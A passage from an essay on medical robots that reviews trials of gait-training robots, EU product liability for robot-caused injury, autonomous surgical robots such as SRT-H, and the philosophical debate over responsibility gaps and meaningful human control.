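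A fair test for lost benefit gives the robot group and the physiotherapy group the same amount of training time. Stampfer-Kountchev, Mildner and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-assisted gait training in people with subacute and chronic stroke*, did this with 100 patients in Austria and a different robot, which moves the feet on two motorised plates. After four weeks, both groups had improved, with no clear difference between them in walking ability or everyday activities. Of the patients who had needed help to walk, six in the robot group and twelve in the physiotherapy group became independent. This comparison is uneven because seven people in the robot group could not walk at all at the start, compared with none in the physiotherapy group. Patients who used the robot reported a greater improvement in their health.

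The trial recorded one serious injury, a hip fracture from a fall, which the researchers judged unrelated to the training. They followed patients for eight weeks after treatment, but only with telephone questionnaires and a diary of falls, and did not test their walking again.

Together, these results make it unlikely that machine-assisted training is useless after a stroke. Later studies, which often used newer machines or added the robot to physiotherapy, have not consistently reproduced the lost benefit that Hornby and Hidler found. Whether a patient loses anything by using a robot also depends on what other training is available. Patients with severe weakness, who can do little training without a machine, seem to gain most from one, and a clinic with few therapists may have no equally intensive alternative. There is still no good evidence that gait robots harm the nervous system in the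 long run, but the trials so far would have been unlikely to detect such harm.

### Drugs and manual therapy

A defender of the Lokomat could object that medicine is full of treatments whose long-term effects nobody fully understands. Iosa and colleagues make this point about manual rehabilitation. They write that therapists belong to competing schools, the science of the recovering brain is incomplete, and many manual techniques would look no better than robots if examined as closely. Marchal-Crespo and Riener mention a large trial that supports this. In it, treadmill training with a harness and human helpers improved walking more than usual care did, but no more than an equally long home programme of strength, flexibility and balance exercises.

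The comparison with drugs is less helpful to the defender. Before a drug company can sell a new drug, it has to test the drug in stages, from a few volunteers to perhaps a thousand patients or more. Many studies of rehabilitation robots appeared only after the robots were on sale. Iosa and colleagues propose similar stages for robots, starting with six to twelve patients, and would allow sales only after a controlled trial large enough to show that the robot is safe and effective.

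They also discuss a difficulty with such trials. A conventional trial needs a standard treatment, but robot training is supposed to work because therapists tailor it to each patient. This problem seems solvable, because researchers can standardise the rules for tailoring, as in the Austrian trial, where therapists followed written rules on when to change the robot's mode, speed and support.

The objection shows that ignorance about mechanisms is not unique to robots. But it gives no reason to use a robot without trials, and a clinic should probably ask for the same evidence about manual methods. A therapist can also notice pain or fatigue and change the next step, while a badly chosen robot program may repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it. This is one reason Iosa and colleagues want a therapist to stay in charge of the training.

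### Who would pay

Datteri's claim about past harm is tested hardest when a patient walks worse years after faultless treatment. A hypothetical case, not from his article, shows how European law would handle this. Suppose a clinic buys a new gait robot in 2027, and in 2040 researchers discover that its pattern of steps has left some patients with a lasting limp. Because the clinic was not careless, the patients would sue the manufacturer instead.

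The European Union also has strict liability for defective products. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, including the Lokomats already in clinics. Under the new directive, patients must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A robot that works as designed can still be defective, because the main test is whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

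Both directives contain a *development-risk defence*, which frees a manufacturer from liability when the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer has to prove this, and the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. Under the new directive, the relevant time is when the product reached the market and also while it remained under the manufacturer's control, which can include the period when the company can supply software updates. A company that could still update its gait robot in 2035 might therefore lose the defence if scientific knowledge by then could have revealed the defect.

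In the invented case, the manufacturer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of long-term effects, because Datteri's article has been in print since 2013. It would reply that raising a general doubt is different from discovering a defect. The patients would answer that a trial with long follow-up could have discovered it. The manufacturer's argument is stronger for the first years of sale, when a ten-year trial would not yet have finished. But the defence also favours companies that sponsor no long-term research, since they leave less knowledge for anyone to use against them. European rules on medical devices reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to keep collecting clinical data after a device goes on sale.

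The answer may also differ between countries, because member states can make manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. New rules of this kind must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific types of product. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not let manufacturers of any product use the defence that a defect could not have been discovered.

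The new directive makes proof somewhat easier. If scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the patient need only show that the disputed element is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The preamble lists an innovative medical device as an example of a complex product. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, but the limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, so patients in the invented case could still sue in 2040.

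These rules don't cover lost benefit well. A patient who walks better than before, but less well than they could have with a therapist, has probably not suffered a personal injury under the directive. The patient may have a stronger claim against the clinic if the staff knew that another treatment had produced better results in trials and never told them.

If the limp was undiscoverable, the manufacturer owes nothing in most member states, and the patient bears any loss that health insurance or social security doesn't cover. European legislators chose this rule partly to avoid discouraging new products. The case is therefore compatible with Datteri's claim that the legal concepts already exist, but under those concepts this patient receives no compensation from anyone responsible for the robot.

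## Surgical robots that act with less human control

In both of Datteri's cases, a person decides what the robot will do. The da Vinci copies the surgeon's hand movements, and the Lokomat repeats a stepping pattern that a therapist has adjusted. Research teams have since built surgical robots that choose their own movements for at least part of an operation. These robots are a harder test of the claim that most questions about past harm can be settled with existing concepts.

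### How others have read the article

Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, reviewed the literature on the ethics of existing surgical robots. They searched eight databases in January 2023, found 1,723 records, and kept 66 works published between 2000 and 2022. They left out works that dealt only with hypothetical machines, such as fully autonomous surgeons. They gave more weight to 21 peer-reviewed works with rich content, including Datteri's article.

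The reviewers cite Datteri for the view that patient benefit is an important test of a surgical robot, and for the observation that malfunctions seldom cause harm. They read him as separating blame from compensation, so one person may deserve the blame while another has to pay. This is a fair reading of his first claim. But they use "prospective responsibility" to mean the duties of surgeons, such as being ready to take over from a failing robot. Iosa and colleagues, who took up Datteri's doubts about the Lokomat, give more attention to his own question of whether to use the robot at all.

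Other authors in the review want hospitals, manufacturers and individuals to share the cost of compensation fairly. Haltaufderheide and colleagues complain that it remains unclear what division would be fair, and whether the appeal to fairness just fills gaps left by a lack of control. The second complaint seems more serious. A manufacturer that pays because its robot was defective is answering for the defect, but if it pays only because somebody has to, the gap in responsibility remains. Marino and Tamburrini would probably accept that, since they think whoever takes the profit should bear the loss. But their principle does not settle how to divide the cost, because the hospital profits from the robot too.

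In a 2024 preprint of the review, Haltaufderheide and colleagues also contrast two ways of describing surgical robots. Some authors treat the robot as a tool entirely under the surgeon's control and conclude that it raises few new questions of responsibility. Others see it as a go-between that changes what the surgeon can feel and do. Datteri does not fully belong to the first group, since he points out that even a teleoperated robot can depart from the surgeon's movements. The reviewers think the tool view becomes inadequate as robots do more by themselves.

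### Levels of autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean how much a machine does without human direction. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues start from a six-level scale of autonomy that Yang and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. For the first four levels, Ficuciello and colleagues work out what the surgeon must be able to do to stay in control.

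| Level | What the robot does | Example | What the surgeon must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | Da Vinci in normal use | Check that the movements match what was intended |
| 1 | Constrains or corrects the surgeon's movements | An instrument that resists entering a forbidden area | Override the correction in time |
| 2 | Carries out a task the surgeon has chosen | ROBODOC, which mills bone for hip replacements | Watch, and stop the robot promptly |
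| 3 | Works out a plan for the surgeon to approve | CyberKnife, which plans radiation treatment | Understand the plan and compare it with others |
| 4 | Performs a whole operation under supervision | None in 2019 | Not worked out |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation without supervision | None in 2019 | Not worked out |

Hospitals mostly use robots at the lowest levels in this table. Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to a January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

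Two robots at the same level can need very different amounts of supervision. ROBODOC works on bone, which engineers can measure precisely beforehand. The research robot STAR stitches intestines, which move as the patient breathes and change shape when an instrument touches them. Ficuciello and colleagues put both at level 2 but argue that a surgeon has to watch STAR much more closely. In 2022 a version of STAR operated on four live pigs. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, the robot needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan that its makers had set in advance.

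### The gallbladder experiment

Newer robots learn from recordings of surgeons. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do part of a gallbladder removal with nobody at the console. The robot had to grip the gallbladder, then clip and cut two tubes, a task of 17 steps. The team did not attempt the rest of the operation.

Two programs control the robot, according to the summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. Every three seconds, a planner uses the five latest camera images to produce an instruction in ordinary English. The instruction is either the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, or a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The other program turns the instruction and the images into about two seconds of movement. Both programs learned by imitation, from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders,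 according to the team's *SRT-H* web page. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for example with a missed grip, and then showed how to recover.

The robot completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders that were not in the training data. Nobody corrected it, although people loaded the clips and changed its tools. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 per cent longer. The planner chose the right next step 97 per cent of the time and correctly identified whether a correction was needed 95 per cent of the time, but it chose the right kind of correction only 70 per cent of the time. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier moves towards both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one.

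All eight organs came from dead pigs, so the robot never had to deal with bleeding or breathing. According to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, the cameras on its wrists were also too bulky for the narrow openings of keyhole surgery. Eight operations is also a small sample, since a robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

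This robot is closest to level 2 on the scale above, because people chose the task. But its planner selected corrections that nobody had approved beforehand.

### Live animals in 2026

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul tested a learned program on live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They then ran the trained program on four others, using two robot arms and an instrument that cuts with electric current. The program completed three operations, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety limit on the joints of one arm stopped the robot before the program could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits in this second group survived the week of observation.

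Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the program the current phase of the operation, and could take back control at any moment. The team had planned to have another program identify the phase, but its answers matched the surgeon's only 24.6 per cent of the time.

Their preparatory tests in a simulator are relevant to judging a programmer's care. The team compared versions of the program, retraining more of the image-processing network on surgical recordings in some than in others. With more retraining, the program predicted the surgeons' recorded movements slightly better, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. A programmer who chose the version that predicted best would therefore have chosen one of the least safe. The team ran each version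 only 16 times, but the difference between the extremes is too large to attribute to chance.

### A clip on the wrong duct

Suppose a hospital one day uses a successor of the gallbladder robot on a patient while a surgeon watches. The robot clips the wrong duct, the surgeon stops it a moment too late, and the patient's liver suffers lasting damage. Engineers find no broken part and no mistake in the code.

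Datteri's division between normal and anomalous behaviour is difficult to apply here. If the robot was designed to clip the correct duct, it departed from its design. But if the design is the learned program itself, the robot behaved normally, because its makers knew it would sometimes be wrong. The *SRT-H* team acknowledges that robots that learn make mistakes, and gave theirs a way to recover from small ones instead of trying to prevent them all.

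The argument for a responsibility gap is the one Matthias made about the Mars vehicle, with a surgeon in place of the operator. The surgeon gave no command to clip that duct, and the programmers can say they trained and tested the program properly. The hospital can cite good trials. If all of this is true, nobody seems to deserve blame.

But it may not all be true. The programmers may have relied on a prediction score alone, which is harder to excuse now that Yee and colleagues have shown how misleading such scores can be. The manufacturer may have tested the robot only on organs without unusual anatomy, or the hospital may have asked one surgeon to watch two robots. These are ordinary failures of care, and we can condemn them without a theory of machine learning. A gap in blame arises only if everyone involved took reasonable care, which covers far fewer cases than all the injuries autonomous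 robots might cause.

### Matching human control to autonomy

Meaningful human control is an attempt to make that class even smaller. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013. The group argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else about the target, does not have meaningful control. Ficuciello and colleagues apply the same idea to surgery. For a surgeon's approval of a robot's action to be more than a formality, the surgeon needs enough time and information to judge the action.

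The demands in the table follow from this. A court or a hospital can also use them to decide when to hold the surgeon responsible. In the case of the wrong duct, the surgeon can be blamed if she supervised the robot carelessly and better supervision might have prevented the injury. If she did everything her role required, she can rebut the charge, and the responsibility may pass to someone else.

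Tamburrini, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier worked with Marino on compensation for harm, but their work left open the problem of harm for which no one can be blamed. Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent this by keeping someone in a position to be blamed.

It does this only in part. The gallbladder robot produces two seconds of movement at a time, and one of the rabbit operations took 15 seconds. A surgeon can hardly check every movement at that speed, so a hospital would have to slow the robot down or make it pause before each clip and cut. Ficuciello and colleagues themselves raise the problem of skill. Few surgeons can stitch tiny blood vessels, which is one reason to automate the task, but a surgeon who cannot do it may not be able to supervise it either. Surgeons may also trust a robot's choice over their own better judgement, and would need training to resist this.

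They also seem too quick to conclude that teleoperated robots (level 0) raise no substantive problems of responsibility because the surgeon obviously keeps control. The da Vinci cases raised several such problems, including faulty instruments and poor training.

Ficuciello and colleagues would give up meaningful control altogether in some emergencies. If an artery in the brain bursts, a robot might stabilise the patient before any surgeon could approve its plan. They propose an extra level between 3 and 4 for robots that may carry out a limited task of this kind without permission. Nobody in the operating room could then answer for the robot's choice. People would instead be responsible for the earlier decision to allow such a robot into the hospital, a decision Datteri discusses under prospective responsibility.

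### Philosophers on the gap since 2013

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is mistaken. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to cover harm done by new machines. People hold one another responsible by judging character, demanding reasons or imposing penalties, and if one of these does not suit a case, another may.

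Peter Königs (2022) takes a less sweeping view in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He asks those who fear gaps to say more exactly when they occur and why they would be bad, and argues that the main reasons for alarm are weak. The case of the wrong duct supports his demand for more exactness about when gaps occur, since clearing everyone of blame took a long list of assumptions. As for why a gap would be bad, a patient whose costs are covered has lost less than those who fear gaps suggest, but may still reasonably want to know what went wrong and whether anyone could have prevented it.

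Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that responsibility gaps are a problem but distinguish four kinds. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to those affected why the harm happened. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot answer to citizens for the systems they use. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build and use a machine do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot fulfil it.

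Distinguishing the four gaps is useful in the case of the wrong duct because one gap can occur without the others. The surgeon may know her duty to intervene but have too little time to fulfil it. Or everyone may have taken care, so that nobody is to blame, while the hospital can fully explain the accident. The planner's instructions in English would help explain it, because engineers could see whether the planner told the robot to clip the wrong duct or the robot missed the right one. The instructions would not show why the planner confused the two ducts.

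### Where Datteri's "most" leaves room

Datteri's article does not discuss surgical robots of this kind, so what follows extends his claims to them. His first claim, that existing concepts settle most cases of past harm, supports the philosophers who argue that the responsibility gap is smaller than others think. If the claim is right, others must describe the remaining cases, much as Königs demands. It does not support Tigard's flat denial that there is a gap, because "most" allows for exceptions. The claim is also compatible with meaningful human control, which hospitals could make a condition for using a robot, much like the liability rule in Datteri's first endnote.

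Compensation may be an exception. A robot might clip the wrong duct in one operation out of a thousand, while surgeons do so in three. If a patient injured by the robot sues under European law, the court may well find that the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The robot would then not be defective, so the manufacturer would not need the development-risk defence. If the surgeon and the hospital were also careful, nobody would owe the patient compensation.

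This outcome can also occur without an autonomous robot. A patient who suffers a known complication despite a human surgeon's care often has nobody to blame and no claim for damages. Countries that dislike this result can set up a fund that compensates patients regardless of fault, for both kinds of surgery.

The loss of an explanation is more specific to robots that learn. A human surgeon can tell the patient what she saw and why she mistook one duct for the other. She may be mistaken or evasive, but the patient can question her. A patient harmed by the robot may get a recording, an instruction in English and an error rate. Datteri defines retrospective responsibility in terms of blame and payment, so his first claim doesn't cover this loss, even if the claim is true.
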